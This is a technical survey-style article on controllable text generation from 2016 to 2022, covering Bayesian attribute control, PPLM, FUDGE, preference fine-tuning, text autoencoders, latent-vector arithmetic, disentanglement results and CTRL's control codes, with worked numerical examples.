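# Controllable text generation from 2016 to 2022 and the safety steering methods that followed

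## The problem of controlling what a language model writes

Controllable text generation is a field of natural language processing in which researchers try to make a program write text with a property they choose in advance, such as a positive tone, a political topic, a formal register or an absence of insults. This property is usually called an attribute. *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the attribute is "positive sentiment" and the text begins with "I am always". A successful system might continue with "happy to see you".

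Researchers developed most of the basic techniques for controlling generated text between 2016 and 2022, largely on film reviews, news topics and short stories. From 2023, people working on AI safety used closely related techniques to make chatbots more truthful or less harmful. How much of the later work was new depends on the details of how the methods operate, and understanding those details requires a few facts about how a language model produces text.

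### From scores to words

A language model estimates which token, a whole word or a fragment of one, comes next given the text so far. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model in *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) has a vocabulary of about 250,000.

At each step the network computes one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. In *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with four candidate words after "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text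 and starts again. Small changes to the scores have large effects; adding 2 to the logit of "your" raises its probability from 0.15 to 0.56 and lowers the probabilities of the other three words.

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text x:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂) · …

The vertical bar means "given". In practice, programs rarely draw from the full vocabulary, because its many unlikely tokens would together be drawn often enough to produce a fair amount of nonsense. Instead, programs often draw from only the ten or so most likely tokens at each step.

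### Weights, activations and the stored past

GPT-2 is a transformer, the standard kind of network for language models. In its 774-million-parameter version, each token enters as a vector, a list of 1,280 numbers, and passes through 36 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector is a running total, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, call a "residual stream". After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits.

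The network's activations are the vectors it computes as it processes a text, so they differ from text to text. Its weights are the numbers that training has fixed, which don't change with the text.

Each layer has a part called attention that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it mixes into the current vector. Keys and values do not change once computed, so the software stores them. Everything that the earlier text contributes to the next token therefore passes through this store. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) made use of this by editing the stored keys and values. They described the edits as gradual reinterpretations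 of the past.

A frozen model is one whose weights stay unchanged while someone controls its output. An ordinary prompt does this, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, because it changes the context and the activations but not the weights. Frozen models appealed to researchers without a large laboratory's budget mainly for practical reasons. One model can be steered toward any number of attributes, and switching the control off restores the model's original behavior.

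### What the controlled model should compute

An ordinary language model supplies p(x), the probability of a text. Control calls for p(x|a), the probability of the text given that it has attribute a. Bayes' rule connects them. The probability that a text is x and also has the attribute is p(x) · p(a|x), where p(a|x) is the chance that text x has the attribute. Dividing by the overall frequency of the attribute gives

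p(x|a) = p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a).

The denominator p(a) is the same whichever text one considers, so it has no influence on how texts compare with one another. Dropping it leaves the form that recurs throughout this literature:

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula combines a base model of general language, which supplies p(x), with an attribute model, which supplies p(a|x). The attribute model only has to classify text and can be very small. Dathathri and colleagues took the idea from image generation and paired a GPT-2 of 345 million parameters with either classifiers of roughly a thousand parameters per attribute or plain word lists.

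Suppose the base model gives text A a probability of 0.004 and text B a probability of 0.001, and the attribute model gives A a 0.1 chance of having a positive tone and B a 0.9 chance. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0004 for A and 0.0009 for B, so B goes from a quarter as likely as A before control to more than twice as likely after it. An incoherent string of positive words might score 0.99 on tone, but its p(x) is so close to zero that the product is too.

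A simple way to sample from p(x|a) is to generate texts with the base model, check each one for the attribute, and discard those that fail. If the check is reliable, the remaining texts are exact samples from p(x|a). Yang and Klein (2021) acknowledge this in *FUDGE* but note that the method "may be highly inefficient in practice". The average number of draws per success is 1/p(a), where p(a) is the constant that dropped out of the formula. If 2% of samples have the attribute, the average is 50 draws, and there is a 36% chance that 50 draws contain no success. Requiring two independent attributes at 2% each raises the average to 2,500.

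The number of samples a user must draw to get one with the desired attribute depends on the attribute. Annotators working for Dathathri and colleagues judged 11.1% of GPT-2's uncontrolled samples to be on the requested topic and 19.3% to have the requested sentiment, which would mean an average of about nine and five draws respectively. That is practical if something can recognise a success. When the researchers drew several samples and let the attribute model pick the best, sentiment accuracy rose to 41.5% but topic accuracy only to 15.8%. Verse is much harder. Yang and Klein had GPT-2 complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, requiring the right metre, a rhyme and a finished sentence, and it succeeded on none of the 154. But if 90% of samples are already free of insults, getting an acceptable one takes only 1.1 draws on average, so discarding failures is a serious alternative to more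 elaborate methods of avoiding them.

### Where control can enter

Surveys divide the alternatives in different ways. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) gives a rough chronology in which autoencoders came first, followed by retraining of large language models and then by methods that leave the large model fixed. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) sorts the methods that act during writing into prompts, changes to hidden layers and changes to output probabilities. Asking where control enters the system helps trace what later safety work inherited.

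| Place | What the researcher changes | What needs training |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | A label in front of each document, which the user later supplies to call up similar text | The whole language model |
| Latent code | The vector into which an autoencoder compresses a sentence and from which it rebuilds it | The autoencoder |
| Activations | The network's internal vectors, adjusted for each new token by following an attribute model's gradient | At most a small classifier |
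| Output probabilities | The chance of each candidate token, raised or lowered by an outside score | Nothing, a classifier or a second language model |
| Fixed added vector | The activations again, but with one vector prepared beforehand | At most the vector itself |

The 2024 survey classifies adding vectors to a language model's hidden layers as "latent space manipulation". This term can be misleading because "latent space" can also mean an autoencoder's compressed code, which is different from a language model's hidden layers.

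Prompting is missing from the table because in 2019 it was a weak form of control. Keskar and colleagues regarded a prompt as a rough guide or starting point for the text. GPT-2 had only learned to continue documents. Present-day models are trained further, first on instructions with suitable responses and then on human preferences between responses, so a plain request for a cheerful paragraph now usually produces one.

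### Pushing harder, and measuring the damage

All of these methods have some equivalent of a dial. In terms of the formula, one can raise the attribute model's term to a power s, the control strength:

p(x) · p(a|x)ˢ

Setting s = 0 gives the base model, and s = 1 gives Bayes' rule. Larger values overweight the attribute. In the example of texts A and B, B is a little over twice as likely as A at s = 1 and about twenty times as likely at s = 2. Yang and Klein mention this adjustment but choose not to use it because it departs from the probability they set out to model.

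Other methods steered more strongly, which made the text less fluent. An attribute model has learned to judge ordinary text, and it can give high scores to text that no one would write. Dathathri and colleagues warn that, without a constraint, their procedure soon produces such "fooling examples". They therefore penalized the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the altered probabilities have moved from the original ones. Evaluating a method requires both its success rate and some measure of how it affected the writing.

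Attribute accuracy is the share of outputs that have the requested property, as judged by people or by a classifier. The two judgments can differ widely. For the same uncontrolled GPT-2 samples, sentiment accuracy was 19.3% according to annotators and 52.2% according to an external classifier. This is probably because annotators could answer "neither", while a classifier that must choose between positive and negative will give neutral text the requested label about half the time.

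Perplexity is the standard automatic proxy for fluency. For a text x of n tokens, it equals p(x) to the power −1/n, where p(x) is the probability a language model assigns to the text. A perplexity of 40 corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice among 40 equally likely tokens. Lower values are taken to indicate more fluent text, though perplexity measures predictability, which is only loosely related to quality. In Yang and Klein's evaluation, Shakespeare's own couplet endings scored 334, against 44 for GPT-2's failed attempts, because the scoring model assigned higher probability to modern English. Perplexities are also hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

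Bland, repetitive text can have excellent perplexity, so papers usually also report distinct n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n words or tokens, and the measure is the number of different n-grams divided by the total length. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts how many n-grams an output shares with a reference text. It suits tasks with a known target, such as rebuilding a given sentence, but is of little use for an open-ended story.

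Human ratings, the obvious final check on generated text, are noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people chose the best of four continuations. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. On sentiment, they agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

### When control counts as safety work

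Much of this research had no stated connection to the dangers of AI. Keskar and colleagues present control as a matter of style, content and task, and they use labels to make the model write text such as horror stories or product reviews. A paper has a safety framing if it presents control as a way to make AI systems honest, harmless or open to human oversight. Papers with this framing may use either new or existing mechanisms.

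Work on controllable generation and work on safety overlapped from early on. *CTRL* and the preference study by Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI both appeared in September 2019. OpenAI's post about the study, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), says the aim was to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans", and gives "don't lie" as an example of the sort of criterion that training should be able to represent. Yet the first tasks, which were to continue a passage from a novel in a positive tone or in vividly descriptive language, were typical of work on controllable generation.

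Labelers first picked the best of four continuations by GPT-2. A second network, the reward model, then learned to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-2's weights to increase the predicted reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model's probabilities. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the new model to the original 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. They also preferred the sentiment model trained on human choices to one trained on a ready-made sentiment classifier in 77% of cases.

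This differs from the frozen-model methods in where the change ends up, since it rewrites the weights. Its target is a close relative, though. Ziegler and colleagues show that, for a reward r(x), the best possible model under their penalty is proportional to

p(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

If the reward is the logarithm of p(a|x), this becomes p(x) · p(a|x)^(1/β), which is Bayes' rule at β = 1 and gives stronger control at smaller β. The match is only in mathematical form, because the sentiment classifier supplied log odds and the human-trained reward was a learned score, neither of which is log p(a|x). The trade-off is also the same, since letting the model move further from the original raised the reward but made the text less natural.

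Researchers working on controllable generation treated preference training as a related method. Dathathri and colleagues used the preference-trained GPT-2 as a baseline for positive sentiment, and Yang and Klein list its training method among ordinary fine-tuning methods for control. The 2022 chronology describes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as gradually becoming infeasible as models grew. That was a reasonable worry for a university group, but it turned out wrong for the field as a whole, since training on human preferences is now a standard stage in building a large language model.

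In December 2019, the PPLM paper also tested its method on detoxification, the reduction of toxic language. It used the same approach as for sentiment, but with a toxicity classifier. The paper noted that someone could use such a model to produce toxic text instead. According to OpenAI, a similar reversal had already happened by accident, when a coding error flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty in a training run while the researchers were asleep. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

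## Controlling attributes through the latent space of a text autoencoder

Before GPT-2, the dominant way to change a sentence's style was to edit its latent code, the vector an autoencoder compresses it into. An encoder network produces the code, and a decoder, which is a language model that receives the code as an extra input, writes a sentence. Training adjusts both networks until the output matches the original. The method is appealing because a vector, unlike a string of words, can be moved by any amount in any direction, such as slightly towards positive sentiment.

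### A code for every sentence

The edited vector has to decode to English, and whether it does depends on how the codes are laid out. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* by decoding points along a straight line between the codes of two sentences. With an ordinary autoencoder, the path from "i went to the store to buy some groceries" to "horses are my favorite animal" ran through "horses are to buy any groceries". The network had learned good codes for individual sentences, but most points between those codes did not decode to usable sentences.

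Their solution was the variational autoencoder (VAE), which had already worked well for images. For each coordinate of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single value. The code is then a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. The decoder has to rebuild the sentence from wherever the draw lands, so neighboring points come to decode to similar sentences. The loss has two parts:

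L = −E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first part is the reconstruction loss, which is low when the decoder assigns the original sentence x a high probability. The second is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution for this sentence, q(z|x), and a fixed standard normal distribution p(z), called the prior. For one coordinate, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and the coordinate then carries no information about the sentence. A coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 adds about 2.3 to the loss, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than 2.3. Without the second part, training would shrink σ almost to zero and the model would become an ordinary autoencoder again.

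With the VAE, the sentences decoded along a line between two codes became readable. One line ran from "i want to talk to you" through "i want to be with you" to "she didn't want to be with him", and every step was grammatical. The codes mostly captured the number of words and their parts of speech, along with some topic information. They captured sentiment less clearly, so "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile" could have similar codes. A smooth latent space therefore doesn't guarantee a usable direction for the attribute someone wants to control.

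### Posterior collapse

The VAE also had a training problem because its decoder, like any language model, uses the preceding words and can predict the next one fairly well without the code. In nearly all of Bowman and colleagues' straightforward training runs, the KL term fell to zero, a failure called posterior collapse after the posterior q(z|x). The encoder produced the same standard normal distribution for every sentence, and the decoder did not use the code.

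Bowman and colleagues used two remedies. KL annealing sets the weight of the KL term to zero at the start of training, so the model is not penalized for storing information in the code, and then gradually raises the weight to one. Word dropout replaces some of the preceding words in the decoder's input with a blank token, so the decoder has more reason to use the code. Even with both, the VAE did slightly worse than a plain language model on a standard language-modeling test. Its loss was 101, of which 2 was the KL term, against 100 for the plain model (lower is better). The VAE's figure is an upper bound, which puts it at a slight disadvantage. The code helped only when the decoder saw no preceding words. In that setting the VAE's loss was 125 against 135, but its samples were no longer plausible English.

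He, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, traced the collapse to the encoder, which lags behind early in training because the distribution it is supposed to match keeps changing with the decoder. The decoder therefore receives uninformative codes and learns to ignore them. They gave the encoder extra training so that it could catch up. Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away*, objected that this took too much time and instead normalized the encoder's outputs across each batch of training sentences, which adds almost no computation.

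### A separate slot for each attribute

A plain VAE has no variable that a user can set to control sentiment. *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) added one by splitting the latent code into two parts. The unstructured part, z, is the ordinary VAE code. The structured part, c, has one slot per attribute, which the user sets directly, for example to positive or negative sentiment. The generator G, a recurrent network that writes one word at a time, receives both parts.

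Simply feeding c to the generator doesn't force it to have any effect. Hu and colleagues therefore trained an attribute discriminator, a classifier that estimates q_D(c|x), the probability that sentence x has attribute value c. This is the attribute model p(a|x) from Bayes' rule, except that here it shapes the generator during training and plays no part when the finished system writes. During training the generator takes a random z and a random c, writes a sentence, and incurs the loss

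L_attr,c = −E[log q_D(c | G(z, c))],

which is high if the discriminator cannot find the requested attribute in the result.

Reducing this loss requires calculating how a small change in the generator's weights would change the discriminator's output. Choosing a single word prevents that calculation, because a tiny change in the logits usually leaves the word the same and occasionally swaps it for another. Hu and colleagues instead gave the discriminator the full vector of softmax probabilities. If "good" has a logit of 2 and "bad" a logit of 1, with no other candidates, the discriminator receives a blend of 73% of the vector for "good" and 27% of the vector for "bad". This blend changes smoothly with the logits. Dividing the logits by a temperature τ below 1 before the softmax sharpens the blend, so that at τ = 0.25 it is 98% "good". Lowering τ towards zero during training brings the blend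 closer to a single word.

A further loss protects everything the user did not ask to change. If switching c from negative to positive also changed the subject of the sentence, the attribute loss would not register it. The encoder already estimates z from a sentence, so Hu and colleagues reused it as a second discriminator:

L_attr,z = −E[log q_E(z | G(z, c))]

This loss is low when the encoder can recover the original z from the generated sentence, whatever the value of c. The complete objective for the generator is

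L_G = L_VAE + λ_c L_attr,c + λ_z L_attr,z,

with both weights set to 0.1. Training alternates between the generator and the discriminator. The discriminator learns from labeled examples and also from generated sentences, with the c that produced each one serving as its label.

The generator learned from about 1.4 million sentences of at most 15 words, taken from IMDB film reviews. The researchers tried three sources of sentiment labels and generated 30,000 sentences with each. A separate classifier, about 90% accurate on real review sentences, classified the generated sentences to test whether they had the requested sentiment. The baseline was a semi-supervised VAE, which also receives labels but has no discriminator.

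| Sentiment labels | Semi-supervised VAE | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2,837 sentences | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| 250 sentences | 67.9% | 70.7% |
| 2,700 single words | 66.0% | 70.1% |

With two possible values, guessing would score 50%. The discriminator added three or four points, while going from 250 labeled sentences to 2,837 added more than fourteen. However, a list of positive and negative words (last row) was about as useful as 250 labeled sentences.

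The labeled data for tense consisted of 5,250 words and phrases, such as "was", "will be" and "in the future". Hu and colleagues gave examples of tense control but no accuracy figure. In one, "this was one of the outstanding thrillers of the last decade" became "this is one of the outstanding thrillers of the all time", which has the right tense but loses "the last decade". They also used examples to support the protective loss. With it, changing the sentiment turned "the film is strictly routine!" into "the film is full of imagination". Without it, "the acting is bad" became "the movie is so much fun". They listed failures, including sentences that changed in unrelated ways, and called for better quantitative evaluation.

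### Rewriting without paired sentences

Hu and colleagues mainly generated new sentences, whereas style transfer starts from an existing sentence and has to keep its content. Pairs of sentences that differ only in style are scarce as training data, so in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017) used two unpaired collections, one negative and one positive, and assumed that both covered the same range of content.

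Their encoder maps a sentence and its style label to a content code, and their generator turns a content code and a style label back into a sentence. To rewrite a negative review, the system encodes it with the negative label and decodes it with the positive one. This works only if content codes mean the same thing for negative and positive reviews. One version of the model used a discriminator to make the two sets of codes indistinguishable. The better version, cross-alignment, compared the outputs instead. One discriminator was trained to distinguish rewritten negative reviews from real positive ones, a second to distinguish rewritten positive reviews from real negative ones, and the generator to fool both. The discriminators examined the generator's hidden states over the whole sentence, so they could detect a small mismatch at the start as it grew.

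The data were 250,000 negative and 350,000 positive sentences from Yelp restaurant reviews, again at most 15 words long. Each sentence took its label from the star rating of the whole review, a shortcut the researchers acknowledged was crude. A classifier found the intended sentiment in 78.4% of the cross-aligned rewrites, compared with 48.3% when only the codes were aligned and 23.2% for a VAE. Hu and colleagues' model scored higher, at 83.5%, and human judges also rated its sentences as more fluent. But when judges considered both whether a rewrite kept the meaning and whether it reversed the sentiment, the two systems were nearly level, at 41.5% for cross-alignment and 41.0% for Hu and colleagues' model.

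The two models' rewrites of "my appetizer was also very good and unique" illustrate the gap. The cross-aligned model wrote that the appetizer was "very cold and not fresh whatsoever". Hu and colleagues' model produced "my bf wasn't too pleased with the beans", which is negative but has little to do with the source. Their model would score higher on an evaluation that measured only the attribute. More than half of each model's rewrites failed the full test.

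### Arithmetic on latent codes

Both of those systems learned about sentiment during training. In *Educating Text Autoencoders*, Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder on Yelp sentences without labels and added the control afterwards. This required a decoder that used the latent code, but a standard VAE had collapsed completely on this data, meaning its decoder ignored the code. An adversarial autoencoder avoids this problem by replacing the KL penalty with a discriminator trained to distinguish the codes from random draws from the prior.

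The adversarial autoencoder had a different fault, which researchers demonstrated in a toy experiment. They generated 500 strings of zeros and ones in five clusters of similar strings and trained an adversarial autoencoder with two-dimensional codes. It rebuilt every string perfectly but scattered the clusters across the code space. The researchers proved that a powerful enough network does equally well under that training objective with any one-to-one assignment of sentences to codes, so the objective does not favor giving similar sentences similar codes.

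Denoising adds a preference for giving similar sentences nearby codes, which the plain autoencoder lacks. During training, the encoder receives a sentence with words randomly deleted, each with a 30% chance, and the decoder has to restore the original. "The food was very good" and "the food was good" can both shrink to "the food good", so the decoder has to give both originals a reasonable probability from the same code. If the decoder's output changes only gradually with the code, it can do this best when the two sentences have nearby codes. With denoising, the clusters reappeared on the toy data. On Yelp, the codes preserved 1.5 to 2 times as many of each sentence's nearest neighbors as they did without it.

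With the space in order, control takes one line of arithmetic. Encode 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, average each group, subtract, and add the difference to the code of the sentence to be changed:

z' = z + λ(mean of positive codes − mean of negative codes)

The control strength λ scales the shift, and a negative value reverses its direction. Suppose the codes have two coordinates. The first happens to follow sentiment, and the second follows subject, with low values for food and high values for service. Three positive sentences have codes (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 0), with mean (3, 1). Three negative sentences have codes (0, 2), (−1, 1) and (−2, 3), with mean (−1, 2). Subtracting the negative mean from the positive mean gives (4, −1). Adding λ times this difference to the code of a complaint about service at (−1, 3) moves it to (1, 2.5) at λ = 0.5, (3, 2) at λ = 1 and (7, 1) at λ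 = 2.

By the last step, the point lies well beyond all six examples, in a region where the decoder has had little training. Its second coordinate has also drifted from service towards food, because the positive sample contained more sentences about food. Averaging over more sentences shrinks such differences when they are accidental, but it does not help if happy customers really do write more about food.

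Shen, Mueller and colleagues reported measurements consistent with both problems. They computed BLEU against the source sentence, so a low score means lost content.

| Method | Accuracy | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, λ = 1 | 36.2% | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| Denoising, λ = 1.5 | 73.6% | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| Denoising, λ = 2 | 91.8% | 7.3 | 61.8 |
| No denoising, λ = 2 | 57.5% | 27.4 | 139.8 |
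| Cross-alignment, trained with labels | 81.7% | 12.4 | 38.4 |

At λ = 1, "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy" became "the food is tremendous and fresh". At λ = 2, it became "the food is gigantic". The middle setting came fairly close to the purpose-built system in accuracy and kept more of the source, but its output was less fluent. For tense, the same method succeeded on 50.3% of sentences according to an automatic check and 44.6% according to human judges. These results are modest, but the method needed only 200 labeled sentences per attribute and no further training. Researchers later applied the same subtraction to the activations of a frozen language model.

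### How separate the attributes really were

Most of this work claimed, or at least aimed for, disentanglement, meaning that each part of the code controls one property without affecting the others. A common technique was to train a discriminator to predict the attribute from the content code while training the encoder to make the discriminator fail. If the discriminator's accuracy ended up near chance, researchers assumed that the content code held no information about the attribute.

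Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, tested that inference. They trained such a model on sentiment with increasingly strong pressure on the encoder, and the discriminator's accuracy fell from 89% to 52%. Then they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on its codes. The new classifier recovered the sentiment 85% of the time at the strongest setting, and 94.5% of the time at an intermediate setting where the discriminator's accuracy was only 58%. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had found the same pattern when trying to remove writers' demographic traits from the representations inside text classifiers. This probably happens because the encoder only has to defeat the particular discriminator it is training against, which it can do by encoding the information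 in a form that discriminator doesn't currently detect.

The test used a different model from those of Hu and colleagues and the two Shen papers, so its result doesn't necessarily apply to theirs. Hu and colleagues' protective loss works differently, by checking that z survives in the output, and none of these papers measured how much sentiment remained in its z. The test does show that a discriminator's failure to detect an attribute doesn't prove the attribute was removed.

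Subramanian and colleagues concluded that control does not require disentanglement. Their model dropped the adversarial loss and used back-translation, in which it rewrites a sentence with a randomly chosen attribute and then learns to recover the original from the rewrite. The content code may still contain the old sentiment, provided the decoder learns to overwrite it. *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation* (Wang, Hua and Wan, 2019) also left content and attribute mixed in one code, and edited that code step by step.

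Any attempt to obtain separate attributes from unlabeled data alone also faces a mathematical objection. Let s be sentiment and t be tense, both independent standard normal variables. Define a = (s + t)/√2 and b = (s − t)/√2. These are also independent standard normal variables, and a decoder can recover s and t from them exactly, so it can write the same sentences with the same probabilities. But changing a alone changes both sentiment and tense, and no amount of unlabeled text can show which pair of coordinates is the right one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that such an alternative exists for every prior with independent coordinates, not only the normal distribution. They also trained more than 12,000 models on images and found that the random seed and settings mattered more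 than the choice of method, and that they could not identify the good models without labels.

The theorem does not rule out methods that use labels or make assumptions about the data. In a follow-up with more than 52,000 models, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) found that as few as 100 labeled images, between 0.01% and 0.5% of each dataset, were enough to select good models. Using the labels in training worked better still, and the results held when labels were coarse or partly wrong. The datasets were all simple image collections with known factors such as shape and position, so the result gives little indication of how many labels text would need. The text systems above already had labels of some kind, and the theorem explains why they needed them but gives no reason to expect those systems to fail.

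A harder problem for text is that content and style are not independent. In *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024) point out that positive food reviews use "tasty" while positive film reviews use "thrilling". A sentiment setting that ignores the subject will therefore produce the wrong words. They allow style to depend on content and prove that a model can still separate the two without style labels under certain conditions, mainly that style affects fewer parts of the text than content does and that the parts they affect don't completely overlap. These conditions are plausible for tense, which shows up mostly in verbs, but less obviously so for a sarcastic tone. The guarantee also covers style only as a block. Within the block, sentiment and tense may still be mixed in the way a and b were, so finding the sentiment direction would take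 some labels.

### Short sentences and small networks

Nearly all the successes involved single sentences from reviews. Subramanian and colleagues criticized the benchmarks built from these sentences for their very short texts and noisy labels, and built new ones from full reviews. In *Control, Generate, Augment*, Russo, Hollenstein and colleagues (2020) controlled sentiment, tense and grammatical number together, with accuracies of 91%, 97% and 96% in automatic evaluation on Yelp. They limited sentences to 20 tokens and called sentence length one of the major limitations of the field. In a sample of 120 sentences, human judges found all three attributes in 80%, but rated only 66% as complete, coherent English.

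Bowman and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and Russo and colleagues also used small networks, with a single recurrent layer. A better decoder was the natural next step, but a better decoder predicts more from the preceding words and relies even less on the code. Longer texts probably add to the difficulty, since one fixed-size vector has to summarize the whole text.

In *Optimus*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft tried to scale the approach up. They used BERT, a pretrained model for analyzing text, as the encoder and a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 as the decoder, and trained the pair on about two million Wikipedia sentences of up to 64 tokens. They fed the code into GPT-2 in two ways, as an extra memory that every layer could attend to and as a vector added to the word embeddings. The memory route was significantly more effective. To prevent collapse, they repeated the annealing schedule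 ten times and stopped penalizing any coordinate whose KL term was already low. The resulting model had lower perplexity than GPT-2 on standard benchmarks, which showed that sentence codes were possible with large pretrained networks.

Large pretrained language models made text autoencoders harder to justify. Using a latent code required training an encoder and adapting the decoder to it, and gave control over only one sentence at a time. GPT-2 already wrote whole passages, and Keskar and colleagues' labels could steer whole documents without a latent code. Li and colleagues saw flexibility as their method's remaining advantage, because labels offer only categories chosen before training, whereas a decoder with a latent space can start from any point in that space.

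## Control codes placed in front of the training text

A control code is a label placed in front of training text. A user can later supply the same label to get similar text. A model trained with these labels directly learns p(x|a), the probability of text x given attribute a, so it needs neither a latent code nor an attribute model to evaluate the text during generation. However, every training text needs a label, and the whole language model has to be trained on the labeled text.

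### Tags in translation and film reviews

Early versions of the idea appeared in machine translation, where a label can determine a choice that the source sentence leaves open. For example, English uses "you" where German has the familiar "du" and the polite "Sie". In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) trained a translation network on 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles. They wrote rules to detect the form of address in each German sentence, then added a polite or informal tag to the end of the English sentence. The network processed the tag as an ordinary token, so its design didn't have to change.

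"Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints" (2016) tagged only half of the training sentences that had a form of address, so that the system would still work without a tag. It also gave random tags to half of the sentences that had none, which taught the network to ignore the tag where it was irrelevant. On 2,000 test sentences containing "you", the system produced 351 polite translations without a tag and 1,728 with the polite tag. It translated "You foolish boy" in the familiar form whatever the tag, because people rarely say those words politely. Later methods of this kind have continued to have trouble when the label conflicts with the surrounding text.

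*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) used a token at the start of the input to specify the target language, so one network could translate between several language pairs. In the same year, Kikuchi and colleagues controlled the length of a text by giving the decoder a running signal of the remaining length, as *Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG* (2019) describes. *Controlling Personality-Based Stylistic Variation with Neural Natural Language Generators* (2018) used a similar label for personality in restaurant descriptions. The model learned the styles but made more errors in meaning.

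In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) controlled six properties of generated film-review sentences at once. Each possible value, such as "negative" or "11–20 words", had its own vector of 20 numbers. At every step, their recurrent network received the six chosen vectors together with the vector for the previous word, so the labels were a constant extra input rather than tokens in the text. The training data were 2.8 million sentences from the website Rotten Tomatoes, with some labels taken from information about the review and others assigned by simple rules. When the network was given a target length, fewer than 3% of the generated sentences missed the requested range by more than two words.

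| Property | Source of the training label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personal voice | Sentence contains "I" or "my" | 100% |
| Descriptive style | At least 35% adjectives | 85.7% |
| Theme, such as plot or acting | Word lists | 91.7% to 99.9% |
| Professional style | Type of reviewer | 72.1% (human judges) |
| Positive or negative sentiment | Reviewer's rating | 86.3% (human judges) |

The human judges chose between two sentences, so guessing would score 50%. The highest figures partly reflect an easy test, because the researchers checked personal voice with the same rule they had used to produce the labels. In a more informative experiment, Ficler and Goldberg removed from the training data all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot. When they requested that combination, every generated sentence was personal and 82.4% were about the plot, compared with 97.8% for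 the model trained on all the data. Training a separate model for each combination would have been impossible here, because this combination had no training examples.

### How CTRL uses its codes

Keskar and colleagues applied the idea to a general-purpose language model. Their model, CTRL, has 1.63 billion parameters, and they described it as the largest publicly released language model at the time. Its 140 GB of training text came from sources including Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books, news sites, Amazon reviews, 45 Reddit forums, translated documents, and collections of questions and answers. The source of each text determined its control code, so nobody had to label the texts by hand. For instance, stories from r/nosleep carried the code Horror, and posts from r/legaladvice carried the code Legal.

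For a text x with code c, the model learns

p(x|c) = p(x₁|c) · p(x₂|x₁, c) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂, c) · …

and training minimizes

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ|x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c),

summed over all the tokens in the training text. This is the ordinary loss for a language model, except that the code is now among the things the model may use to predict each token.

The loss doesn't require the model to use the code, but using it improves the model's predictions. Suppose a certain word comes next 40% of the time in horror stories and 2% of the time in reviews, and the training data contain equal amounts of each. If nothing reveals the source, the model's best estimate is 21%. With the code, it can estimate 40% for horror stories and 2% for reviews, which lowers the average loss for that word from 0.51 to 0.39. If the earlier text already makes the source obvious, the code adds almost no information, so training does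 little to make the model rely on it.

Keskar and colleagues split the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the domain code, which names the source, at the start of each one. Every later position can attend to the first token, so the code is available for every prediction. It also influences the first word, which a user of an ordinary language model can affect only by writing a prompt.

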